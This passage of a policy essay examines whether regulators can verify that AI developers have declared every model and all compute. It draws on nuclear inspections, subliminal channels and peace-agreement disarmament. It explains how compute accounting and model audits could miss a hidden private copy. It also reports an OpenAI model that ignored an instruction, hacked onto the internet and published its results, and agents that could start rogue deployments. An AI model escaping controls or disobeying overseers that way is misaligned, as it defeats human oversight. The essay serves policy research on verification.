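Banerjee and Aarne also recommend that organisations plan for the possibility that the audit missed something. An organisation could give a model narrow tasks, run it where it can do little damage and check its actions while it works. A government department that buys a model can do all of this without the developer's permission. The developer's own staff are harder to protect in this way, because the people who would set the limits may include the person the model secretly serves.

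## Whether outsiders can know they have been shown everything

Even a good audit cannot clear a model that the developer left off its list of models. People who think hidden control can survive oversight consider this list the easiest thing to falsify. Those who think hidden control is hard to maintain answer that a model needs chips, electricity and staff, so hiding one would mean keeping it out of several sets of records. Critics of access limits add that few assessors have the right to demand a complete list.

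Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem in 1991. They now ask separately whether everything in a declaration is true and whether the declaration is complete.

### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited the nuclear sites it declared, and they found its declared uranium in place. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the agency much wider powers, and in 1991 its inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors had visited for years, in buildings that were not on their list.

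The inspectors had done what the rules required, which was mainly to check that nobody had diverted the declared material. Iraq's account of that material was largely correct. In principle the agency could already look for undeclared material, but its routine procedures gave inspectors few ways to do so.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the *Additional Protocol*, a supplementary agreement that states can choose to accept. Those that do must declare much more than their nuclear material, including related research, the manufacture of certain equipment and the use of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit at short notice, usually 24 hours, and can wipe surfaces to check for the microscopic particles that enrichment leaves behind. To hide a plant, a state would have to make both its purchases and any particles inspectors might find consistent with a false declaration.

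Even with the protocol in force, the agency reports only that it found no indication of undeclared material in a state, without certifying that there is none. Assessors of AI companies could usefully copy the agency's wording.

A developer that gives outsiders only a list of its models and their test results discloses roughly as much as Iraq did to nuclear inspectors before 1991. An AI equivalent of the Additional Protocol to nuclear safeguards agreements would also cover the chips a company buys or rents, its large training runs, the model versions its staff use in-house and who can copy the weights. It would let inspectors visit any of the company's data centres at a day's notice. The White House Accord requires none of this, though the verifiers proposed in the FRONTIER Act could demand much of it if Congress passed the bill.

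A right to search is not enough if outsiders never use it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors go to any facility in a member state at short notice. The state cannot refuse, but nobody has ever exercised this right.

The comparison with nuclear inspection has a serious weakness because models, unlike uranium, can be copied. Removing uranium leaves a shortfall in the store, but copying a model leaves the original in place, and the only trace may be a log entry, if the system kept one. Running the copy still requires chips, which are physical objects that someone made and sold. Most proposals for checking whether AI developers have disclosed everything therefore start with the chips.

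### The missile count that could carry messages

Verification equipment can contain a hidden channel. In 1978 the United States was considering a scheme that would let the Soviet Union verify the number of Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviets could then check that the number was within an agreed limit, but they could not aim a first strike at the occupied silos alone. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that each message in the scheme needed a digital signature, a code that the Soviets could check and the Americans could not forge.

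Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories discovered that the signatures could carry extra information. The Americans could read every message, confirm that it contained only what both sides had agreed, and still miss something that the Soviets could read. The earliest version of this *subliminal channel* carried only a couple of bits, or yes-or-no answers, per message. But identifying one silo among 1,000 takes about ten bits, so a handful of messages could have revealed a location that the scheme was supposed to protect.

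Simmons (1985) explains in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that even detecting such a channel could be as difficult as breaking the encryption beneath it, so reading the messages more carefully would not have helped. By 1998 the most popular signature schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits. The United States never used the missile scheme, but Simmons attributed this to its cost, not to the flaw he had found (ScienceBlogs, 2018).

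Cryptographers then looked for schemes without hidden channels. Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, proposed that the host country slightly alter each message before passing it on. The alterations would scramble anything hidden in the message, but the receiver could still check that it was genuine. Desmedt considered the problem solved after five years, though a sender might still hide information in the timing of messages, which needed a separate remedy. His method for full signatures was also less practical than his method for simple authentication.

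An AI developer has a similar reason to be wary of an outsider's monitoring device. The device would sit close to the model's weights, and its reports could contain hidden information. The outsider, in turn, would worry that the developer could influence those reports. Both sides would need to examine the design before installation and be able to check that the installed device matched it.

Simmons's discovery means that an overseer can read every record a company supplies, confirm that each is what the two sides agreed, and still not have shown that the records carry nothing else. It does not imply that developers send secret instructions through their audit reports.

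### Six layers of checking

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, July 2025), a working paper, sets out the fullest plan for finding undeclared AI work. The plan is meant for governments that do not trust one another, but a regulator dealing with a company faces much the same task. Verifiers first have to check that declared work is what the developer claims, then that known data centres are doing nothing else and that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

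Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three use hardware and three depend on people:

| Layer | What it adds against undeclared computing or models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | Chips record traces of what they ran, so verifiers can spot a job or model that nobody declared. | Technical problems remain unsolved, suppliers may be untrustworthy, and some existing chips might need replacing. |
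| **Network taps** | Devices intercept the data passing between chips and check it against the declared work. | Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from this traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job. |
| **Analog sensors** | Power meters and similar instruments help to estimate the total computing, which verifiers compare with the declared jobs. | Verifiers need secure computers of their own to re-run some of the jobs. |
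| **Whistleblower programmes** | Staff can report a model or site that no instrument covers. | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. |
| **Interviews** | Inconsistent accounts may point to something missing from the declaration. | Some people lie well. |
| **National intelligence** | Agencies can look for hidden sites and projects without the developer's cooperation. | Other parties may be unable to check what an agency reports. |

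The independence of the layers matters more than the strength of any one of them. If each of the six had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, a figure invented for illustration, and the chances were independent, together they would expose it about 88% of the time. An outside evaluator at an AI company can currently hope for two of them, interviews and tips from staff, which on the same assumptions would expose it 51% of the time. But these two are not very independent, because both depend on whether the same few people talk.

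Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical difficulty they identified, including many ways of cheating, but these answers often still need research. They expect that people could get round the hardware layers until engineers make substantial progress, and many of the devices do not exist yet. The layers that depend on people could begin much sooner.

A tap or meter covers only the cluster it is attached to, so inspectors need another way to establish that there are no other clusters. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make advanced chips. Inspectors could use existing technology to count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras. Later, they could also check a chip's location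 by measuring how quickly it responds to servers in known places, although someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the response.

Chipmakers' sales records would be quite useful to a regulator. A company's own purchase records would not show the chips it rents from a cloud provider or borrows from a partner, but the chipmaker's records would at least show who bought those chips.

The six layers are designed to catch only the use of thousands of chips over several months, because watching anything smaller would intrude on many ordinary users. They therefore don't cover most of the channels an individual executive might want, or a good deal of research. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, required the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. He considers a cluster that small effectively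 undetectable.

One way to lower the limit is to prohibit unmonitored chips instead of trying to find out what they are used for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored sites. An inspector who found a larger unmonitored cluster would not have to prove that it had run a forbidden model, because the cluster itself would break the rule. The treaty is meant to halt the development of superintelligence, and few governments would accept such a strict rule for any lesser purpose. A regulator could still apply a version of it to the roughly six companies at the frontier.

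Scher's catalogue of 28 checks on secret research includes having at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that no forbidden work is under way. At least one of them would have to lie to protect a large project. But if one engineer had helped an executive keep a private copy of a model, all five could sign honestly without knowing about it. The catalogue also includes testing models for gains in ability that a company's declared research cannot explain. This might reveal a secret research programme, but it would not detect a copy of an existing model.

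### What a 2% error can hide

The sensors and the re-running of jobs both serve *compute accounting*. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did. Verifiers check the entries, partly by re-running some of the jobs, and add up the computing that the declared work needed. If the remaining capacity is too small for a violation, they conclude that none took place.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and verifiers examine a 30-day period, for a total of 3 million chip-days. If the verifiers' accounting could be wrong by 2%, 60,000 chip-days are in doubt, which is enough to run 2,000 chips for the whole period.

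An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 2,000 of them would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in 30 days. That is twice the largest training run the draft treaty would allow, and about half the computing that went into DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. A model trained with that amount would be well behind the frontier in late 2026, but altering an existing frontier model usually takes far less computing than training one from scratch.

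A private copy needs even less compute. One person's copy running on 16 chips would use 480 chip-days in the month, or 0.016% of the total. Verifiers would have to reduce their error by a factor of 125 before they could detect it.

Longer observation reduces only some kinds of error. If each day's estimate were wrong by about 2% in a random direction, the errors would partly cancel, and the typical error over 30 days would fall to about 0.4%, or about 365 chips. Averaging does not reduce an error that is the same every day. Verifiers could easily make such an error because they have to judge how efficiently a declared job should have run, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved research problems.

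Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras as well as adding up the plutonium at a plant, because measurement errors can hide a dangerous amount of it. At a plant that separates 8,000 kilograms a year, a 1% error amounts to 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb. Nobody has agreed on a comparable threshold for AI, and for hidden control it would be very small.

A developer's claim to have accounted for all its computing is hard to interpret unless the developer also states the margin of error and the smallest omission the check would have caught. Accounting to within 2% would be excellent evidence against a secret training run as large as the developer's main one, but no evidence against an executive's private copy of a model, which could run on less than 2% of the computing.

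Checks that identify models could work better here than checks that add up computing. If every chip reported a hash of the model it had loaded, a copy that matched no entry in the company's register would stand out however little it ran. Scher also lists the stricter option of restricting chips to approved models. Both ideas depend on security features inside the chips. Baker and colleagues consider these features the most revealing layer, but one with unsolved technical problems.

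### Whether the examined model is the one in use

Even when a company hides no chips, the model an assessor tests may differ from the one that answers customers or staff. As a basic check, the assessor can choose when to compare the hash of the weights it tested with the hash reported by the computers serving users.

The report is hard to trust because the company owns the computers. Scher and Thiergart suggest using *trusted execution environments*, protected areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved and don't reveal the model to either side. Nvidia's chips already offer a version of this. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced government. A leading AI company with the chips in its own building would also be hard to defend against.

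An assessor without such hardware could sample the answers that the company's system gave to real requests and run the same requests on the model it examined. If the answers matched, they probably came from the same weights. But the same model can give slightly different answers to the same request because of small variations in how the chips carry out the arithmetic, so the assessor has to control these variations or decide how much difference to tolerate. Anthropic's prototype for tracing outputs to a specific set of weights has the same purpose.

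Sampling is likely to catch a large substitution. If 1% of requests went to a different model, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling is much less likely to catch one person's private copy, which might answer a few hundred requests a day among many millions. If that copy keeps no logs, its answers will not be in the sample at all.

Matching weights are not quite enough either. OpenAI notes that the *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and lets it retry failed steps, can determine whether an ability shows up in a test. The system prompt also affects behavior, as Grok's altered instructions showed. An assessor should record the prompt, tools and safety filters along with the hash, and compare them with what users get.

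Most assessments so far have relied on the company's word for much of this. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access through a programming interface to the final model and a version without guardrails. OpenAI also provided the model's raw written reasoning, a guide to setting up the harness and updated answers to a questionnaire. This was more access than a customer gets. But an evaluator cannot tell from an interface which weights are behind it, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published.

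A year earlier, METR had tried to rely less on trust by asking OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. The public cannot judge how much confidence the answers justified, because METR redacted details and specific wording from the checklist. METR's Lucas Sato wrote that none of the redactions affected its conclusions.

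A checklist can't establish that the answers are true, but it makes someone at the company give a definite answer, and a false answer is harder to explain later than an omission. It can also expose honest mistakes. When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk assessments, its follow-up questions helped the company discover internal miscommunications about how it had trained its models, so until then Anthropic could not have given a complete account even if it had wanted to.

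### What METR received from four companies

The broadest attempt to see what developers have in-house is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing. Between 16 February and 16 March, METR assessed each company as a whole rather than a single model awaiting release.

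This addressed a gap, since a test tied to a release cannot cover a model that the company keeps to itself. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) credits the wider access with allowing METR to set a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. The report concludes that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company.

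That second finding is only modestly reassuring about deliberate control channels, because a leader who kept one would have no reason to order an investigation.

METR had to rely heavily on the companies to tell it which models were their strongest. Its published summary describes model access and information from each company, but no search of servers or comparison with a full register of models. The information allowed some cross-checking. If a company had reported rapid progress and heavy use of AI by its staff but supplied a mediocre model, METR would have had good reason to ask questions. The mismatch would have been less obvious if the company had withheld a model that was only slightly better than the one it supplied, or one that only a few people used.

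The terms also limited what the public could learn about whether the report was complete. Any company could leave without explanation at any time before it approved the release of its non-public information. The report names four companies, but readers cannot know whether a fifth took part and then left. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the redactions were highly relevant to its conclusions. It removed some interesting supporting details without any notice.

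METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies affected the pilot's design and how hard it argued over redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. However, METR stood by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the final report, a clear improvement on many earlier arrangements.

An assessment of this kind also goes out of date quickly. A model that finished training on 17 March would have fallen outside the period without anyone concealing it. A similar gap arose openly that spring with METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assessed a risk report that Anthropic had dated February. METR noted that both the report and its own review covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so neither applied to the newer Claude Mythos Preview. Anyone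 who read only the conclusions could easily have thought they described Anthropic's strongest system.

More frequent assessments would shorten these gaps. METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second assessment for August to October.

### The models the public had not seen by late 2026

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to measure how quickly the company was improving its models. Anthropic supplied data on training and computing, test results for unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's report of 5 November referred to three unreleased models. One had finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. The report also mentioned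 a model from 2022 that Anthropic had never released.

METR called the three models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, the codenames Anthropic gave it, and understood that Anthropic used different names internally. Using separate names makes sense for security, but it makes a list of models harder to check. An evaluator who came across an internal name in a document or interview could not easily tell whether it referred to one of the three or to a fourth model that nobody had mentioned.

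Including the unreleased models also changed the results. In its technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had estimated that its progress had accelerated to 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR estimated 1.9 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed the difference to its data on new models that were not yet public. The difference is small compared with METR's uncertainty, which ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times. Still, the figure based on fewer models understated the acceleration inside the company.

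Readers had to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He reasonably argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that the redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates.

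Later in November, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen anonymous sources, that both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models much more capable than their public ones. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) reports that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*.

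AI developers have internal models stronger than the ones they release, but outsiders do not know how many there are, how much stronger they are or who can use them. Outsiders also tend to learn about successes first. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes an OpenAI model that made headlines in May 2026 for its mathematics. The model had also ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and published them. OpenAI disclosed this in July, at least ten weeks after it happened.

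The gap makes exclusive access more plausible than it was when Davidson et al. described it, and it makes an extra, unlisted model harder to spot among the legitimate ones. But an unreleased model is not in itself an undisclosed control channel, since METR or a board committee may know about it.

The companies may also stop releasing some models. According to Axios, staff at both have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only, though neither company has announced such a plan. An Anthropic spokesman replied that keeping a model secret does not make it safe. If companies did keep models internal, checks that start when a developer prepares a release would never happen for those models, and oversight would depend on someone having the right to ask which models a company has.

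In the United States, very few people have even a weak version of that right. California requires the largest developers to report on the risks of their internal use of AI every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The reports go privately to a state emergency office, where a single scientific adviser reviews them. Transformer found that the law does not specify what the reports must contain. An earlier version of the bill would have made them public, but companies successfully opposed it.

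## Why parties to power-sharing agreements keep hidden reserves

An outsider who discovered an undeclared model would still have to work out why the company had kept it. People who think hidden control can survive oversight would probably suspect that the company planned to use the model against someone. People who think hidden control is hard to keep might agree, since few would run such a risk without a strong motive. Critics of access limits would more readily believe an innocent explanation, because companies withhold so much for commercial reasons.

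Civil wars provide a lot of evidence on hidden reserves, while AI companies provide almost none. Governments and rebels who make peace have to give up soldiers and weapons they might need later, and they have often kept some in secret.

### The commitment problem

Two armed groups may both prefer a peace deal to more fighting and still fail to make one. Suppose rebels agree to disband their army in return for seats in the government. Once the army is gone, the rebels could not stop the government from taking back the seats. The government may sincerely promise not to, but it cannot bind itself to keep that promise once it is stronger. Political scientists call this the *commitment problem*.

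In influential work on war in the 1990s, James Fearon, a political scientist now at Stanford University, argued that rational leaders may fight a war that leaves both sides worse off because neither can rely on the other's promises, or because each misrepresents its own strength. A hidden reserve involves both problems, since it lets a party sign a deal that it doesn't fully trust, but only by misleading the other side about its remaining strength.

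A hidden reserve can be tempting because it reduces what a party loses if the other side betrays it. In an invented example, a party values an honoured deal at 50, sees a 30% chance of betrayal, and would have 10 left after a betrayal. The deal is worth 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 10 = 38 to that party. If a hidden reserve would leave it with 40 after a betrayal, the deal is worth 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 40 = 47, which is 9 more than without the reserve.

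Suppose the party loses 30 if inspectors find the reserve. The expected penalty outweighs the benefit of 9 only if the chance of discovery is above 30%. The party in this example never plans to break the deal and keeps the reserve only because the other side might break it.

Inspectors can deter such a party by searching harder, but other changes also affect how hard they have to search:

| Situation | What the reserve adds | Chance of discovery needed to deter it |
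|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9 | 30% |
| The penalty doubles to 60 | 9 | 15% |
| An outside guarantee leaves a betrayed party with 25 instead of 10 | 4.5 | 15% |
| The chance of betrayal falls to 10% | 3 | 10% |
| The chance of betrayal rises to 50% | 15 | 50% |

In this example, a guarantee that only partly protects the weaker side is as useful as doubling the penalty. The last row shows how one reserve can lead to another. A party that discovers its partner's secret weapons will think betrayal more likely, so it has more reason to hide some of its own.

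The calculation is different for a party that plans to attack. If its reserve would let it seize everything, and it values that at 90, it gains 52 more than the 38 it could expect from complying and keeping no reserve. If the only consequence of discovery were a penalty of 30, even certain discovery would not deter it. Inspectors would have to find the reserve early enough to prevent the attack.

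### Guarantees, shared power and spoilers

In *Committing to Peace*, Barbara Walter compares attempts to negotiate an end to civil wars between 1940 and 1992 and finds that only a third led to a settlement that the parties carried out. The fighters almost always went back to war unless a third party stepped in to enforce or verify the terms. This fits the commitment problem well, because an outsider can protect people who have just given up the means to protect themselves. But outsiders may also choose to guarantee deals that already look promising, which would make their guarantees seem more effective than they are.

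The guarantor's interests also matter. Fearon (2017) points out that civil wars in the Middle East and North Africa affect the major powers more directly than those in most other regions. A power with that much at stake has more reason to intervene, but the parties may be more inclined to doubt its neutrality.

Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie examined 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998, and recorded whether each settlement shared political, military, territorial and economic power. Using survival analysis, a statistical method for studying how long something lasts, they found that peace was more likely to endure when the settlement shared more kinds of power.

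They argue that sharing power in several ways makes former enemies feel safer. A group with its own officers in the national army and control of a province does not lose everything if the government dismisses its ministers. In the example above, the party would have more left after a betrayal and so would have less need for a reserve. The finding has much the same weakness as Walter's, since parties that already trust each other may agree to share more. In a separate study of 16 settlements, Hartzell and Hoddie found that peace was also more likely to last where the parties fully carried out the military sharing they had promised.

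None of this helps much if a leader does not want to share power. Stephen Stedman called people who try to wreck a settlement *spoilers*. In *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000), he distinguishes spoilers who stay outside an agreement from those who sign it and then undermine it. Someone who signs in bad faith has to comply enough to look sincere while keeping enough strength to fight.

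Stedman also classifies spoilers by their aims. A *limited* spoiler has a particular grievance, a *greedy* one wants more whenever more seems easy to get, and a *total* one wants all the power. GSDRC's *spoiler problems in peace processes*, a summary of his work, explains that concessions may satisfy a limited spoiler and a greedy one may settle if war becomes damaging enough, but no agreement can accommodate a total spoiler. An inspector may not be able to tell these types apart by the weapons they hide, because all three might hide the same ones, and so might a frightened party that wants the agreement to work.

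### The armies that survived Angola's peace agreement

Angola's civil war began in 1975, when the country became independent from Portugal. The Soviet Union and Cuba supported the governing party, the MPLA, while South Africa and the United States backed the rebel movement UNITA, led by Jonas Savimbi. The two sides signed a peace agreement, the Bicesse Accords, on 31 May 1991.

Human Rights Watch's *Angola* (1994) gives the military terms. Both armies had to enter assembly camps by 1 August 1991. Some soldiers would join a new national army of 50,000, drawn equally from the two sides, and the rest would return to civilian life before elections in September 1992. Neither side could buy new weapons.

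The accords therefore provided for a shared army, but not a shared government. In Meijer's *From military peace to social justice*, a 2004 collection on the Angolan peace process, the sociologist Christine Messiant argues that this made the election winner-take-all. UNITA had rejected a coalition before the vote because it expected to win. Until the vote, its only bargaining power was its army, while the MPLA kept the state's money, administration and broadcasters.

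The United Nations sent 350 unarmed military observers and about 90 police observers, and later added 400 people to watch the election. According to UN Peacekeeping, the mission's main military task was to verify that joint monitoring teams from the government and UNITA were doing their work. So the UN mostly checked the parties' own monitoring, similar to how an auditor under the White House Accord checks a developer's internal controls. The UN had recently used more than ten times as many officials in Namibia, which had about an eighth of Angola's population. Margaret Anstee, who led the Angolan mission from early 1992, compared her job to flying a 747 with only enough fuel for a much smaller plane.

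The mission's baseline was also uncertain. The UN expected 49,800 UNITA soldiers in the camps, whereas Human Rights Watch put UNITA's strength at about 65,000. More than half of those 65,000 were irregular fighters, so the two figures may reflect different ways of counting. But *UN Peace Operations In Lusophone Africa* (Malaquias, 1998) notes that the UN worked from what the parties declared. A soldier UNITA didn't declare would not have counted as missing.

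The progress figures were misleading too. By August 1992, 85% of UNITA's expected troops were in camps, compared with 37% of the government's, according to the Peace Accords Matrix, a database of peace agreements. UNITA looked far more cooperative. But its soldiers remained a disciplined army in the camps, and by early September it had discharged only 24% of them, compared with 45% for the government. The government's attendance was low partly because its camps were short of food and many soldiers rioted or went home.

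At the ceremonies that made them civilians, some UNITA soldiers still waited for orders from their commanders, according to UN officials who were watching. UNITA also kept its trucks away from inspectors. In mid-1992 there were reports, some from two senior officials who had defected, that UNITA had a secret army of 20,000. The two parties' joint commission searched the country with the UN's help and found no firm evidence. Human Rights Watch doubts that this settled the matter, because the UN had poor intelligence and lacked the transport and staff to investigate properly. Malaquias adds that the UN mission could not investigate widespread reports of hidden weapons.

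The government broke the agreement as well. It moved elite soldiers into a new paramilitary police force, the Ninjas, which it trained and equipped while its regular army disintegrated. The force was public, but because the government classed it as police, it was left out of the demobilisation count and largely escaped UN supervision. According to Human Rights Watch, both sides apparently kept secret armies too.

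### What the observers knew before the vote

The observers could not prove that UNITA had a secret army, but they knew that neither side had disarmed. Less than three weeks before the election, The Independent reported that only 1,500 soldiers had joined the new national army. *Semblance of unity for Angola's election* (Maier, 1992) reported on 27 September, two days before voting began, that some 40,000 soldiers from the old armies were still in service. Maier put the government's new police force at about 20,000, and UN military sources told him that Savimbi was setting up a "personal safety corps".

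Both old armies officially ceased to exist the same day. Diplomats told Maier this was largely symbolic, though they hoped it would calm people before the vote.

The MPLA won the parliamentary election with 54% of the vote to UNITA's 34%. President José Eduardo dos Santos led Savimbi by 49.6% to 40.1%, just short of the majority needed to avoid a second round. UNITA alleged fraud and withdrew from the new army on 5 October. Investigators went to all 18 provinces but found no conclusive evidence of fraud large enough to change the outcome.

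UNITA then began to seize towns. At the end of October the fighting reached the capital, Luanda, where at least 1,200 people died in two days. The Ninjas and armed MPLA supporters attacked UNITA's offices and killed its officials in towns across the country. By late January 1993 UNITA controlled 105 of Angola's 164 municipalities, and the UN Secretary-General reported that the country had in effect returned to civil war.

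Even then, people disagreed about what UNITA had wanted its army for. The government said UNITA had attempted a coup, and cited diaries it had captured from UNITA officials. Human Rights Watch examined the diaries and thought UNITA was more likely using the threat of war to get a better share of power. Many UNITA leaders were in Luanda when the fighting began there, which would have been reckless if they had planned it. Malaquias, however, thinks UNITA had clearly prepared for defeat at the polls.

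The commitment problem explains quite well why UNITA would keep an army before an election that could leave it with nothing, but it does not excuse seizing towns after losing a vote that the UN called generally free and fair. Keeping the army in reserve was therefore weaker evidence of bad intent than how UNITA used it, but waiting for the stronger evidence led to a great many deaths.

### Why officials accepted a false declaration

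A second agreement, the Lusaka Protocol of November 1994, corrected several of these faults. UNITA would get posts in the government, and both sides had to give the UN reliable and verifiable information about their troops, weapons and locations, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *Lusaka Protocol*. The UN sent about 7,000 peacekeepers.

In March 1998 UNITA declared that it had disarmed completely. The UN and the three countries monitoring the agreement accepted this, although senior officials knew it was untrue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Angola Fighting Reveals Rebels’ Dirty Little ‘Secret’*. A refugee told the newspaper that UNITA had buried its good weapons and handed in the useless ones. The officials hoped that political progress would eventually make the hidden troops irrelevant, but by the end of the year the country was at war again.

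There was some reason to overlook the weapons, since a place in government might have made them unnecessary if UNITA had kept them out of fear. But UNITA also earned large sums from diamond mines in territory it controlled, and the agreement gave it little reason to surrender that territory. Lusaka is therefore some evidence against the view that sharing power solves the commitment problem, though the parties did not form the joint government until April 1997.

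GSDRC's summary lists pressures that can stop an organisation from recognising a spoiler, including earlier commitments to it and a habit of assuming good faith. AI evaluators that depend on a developer's goodwill face milder forms of these pressures, and may be reluctant to conclude that the developer misled them.

### Mozambique and Northern Ireland

Mozambique's government and the rebel movement RENAMO signed a peace agreement in October 1992, days after Angola's election. Each soon accused the other of hiding its best soldiers. The government announced that its army was some 12,000 smaller than everyone had thought. RENAMO allegedly sent children, elderly people and disabled people to the camps with obsolete weapons.

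The suspicions in Mozambique were much the same as in Angola, but the country held its election in 1994 and did not return to full-scale war. Malaquias gives much of the credit to the UN, which sent 5,500 peacekeepers, spent nearly $1 billion and led the commission that formed the new army. The UN also insisted on forming that army before the vote, and donors paid for RENAMO to become a political party. RENAMO withdrew from the election a day before it began, but returned after diplomats promised to investigate its complaints and neighbouring countries threatened to act if it resumed the war.

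RENAMO also had fewer military options than UNITA, and neither side in Mozambique had oil or diamonds to fight over, so the UN's methods may explain only part of the success. The remaining weapons were still dangerous, and fighters whom RENAMO had kept for two decades took part in a smaller insurgency from 2013.

Verified disarmament went further in Northern Ireland. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 set a two-year target for paramilitary groups to give up their weapons. The main republican group, the Provisional IRA, missed it, and disputes over its weapons repeatedly disrupted the new power-sharing government. In September 2005 an independent commission under the Canadian general John de Chastelain reported that the IRA had put all its arms beyond use. The commission had watched the disarmament and compared the quantities with estimates from the British and Irish security forces. A Catholic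 and a Protestant clergyman also witnessed it.

A few months later a separate monitoring body said it had received reports that some weapons remained. If the reports were right, the leadership might have lied, or local members might have kept guns without its knowledge. They didn't end the peace process, and the largest unionist party entered government with Sinn Féin, the party linked to the IRA, in 2007. By then the IRA had ended its campaign, and both governments had strong reasons to uphold the settlement. A few hidden guns were therefore a much smaller threat than an intact army was in Angola.

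### How far the comparison applies to AI developers

A developer that accepts oversight makes itself more vulnerable. It may fear that a regulator will leak its secrets, or that a future government will use powers meant for safety to punish the company. A founder who lets a committee overrule him may worry about who will sit on it in five years. Either could keep a side agreement or a private copy of a model as insurance, without planning to misuse it.

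But a developer that thinks a regulator has abused its powers can sue, and a regulator can fine a developer that conceals something. Savimbi and dos Santos had no court that both would obey. Courts make betrayal harder and increase the penalty for concealment, so a developer in a country with a working legal system has a much weaker excuse for concealment than UNITA had. The comparison with civil war is closer for an agreement between governments, since no court could reliably force a powerful state to comply.

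Software is easier to hide than an army. UNITA had to feed its soldiers, while a copy of a model needs only storage until somebody runs it. De Chastelain's commission could watch the IRA's rifles being put beyond use, but nobody can confirm that a company has destroyed the last copy of a file. A hidden model is therefore cheap to keep and unlikely to be found, which in the worked example makes a reserve more tempting even to an honest party, although a model loses its value sooner than a rifle.

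AI companies also have thousands of employees who can resign and talk to a journalist or regulator. Leaving UNITA was far more dangerous, yet two of its senior officials still defected and reported a secret army. So a developer's staff are a better safeguard than anything the UN had in Angola, if enough of them know about the reserve.

War also tests claims about strength. Within a few months of the 1992 election, everyone in Angola could see how much of its army UNITA had kept. A developer and its overseer may never have a comparable test, so the overseer could underestimate a hidden model for years.

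UNITA's army was useful mainly as a threat or in a war, but an executive can use a private copy every day while the agreement holds and the auditors report no problems. This difference matters most for judging intent, because fear of betrayal might explain an encrypted copy that nobody has ever run, but it is a poor explanation for one the executive uses daily.

A developer that only wanted insurance could also ask for it openly. The agreement might let it leave a sealed copy with a third party, for release only if a court found that the overseer had broken the terms. A developer could reasonably reject one arrangement because it did not trust the third party. But if it rejected every arrangement and kept a secret copy anyway, insurance would no longer be a convincing explanation.

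### Sharing control of an AI project

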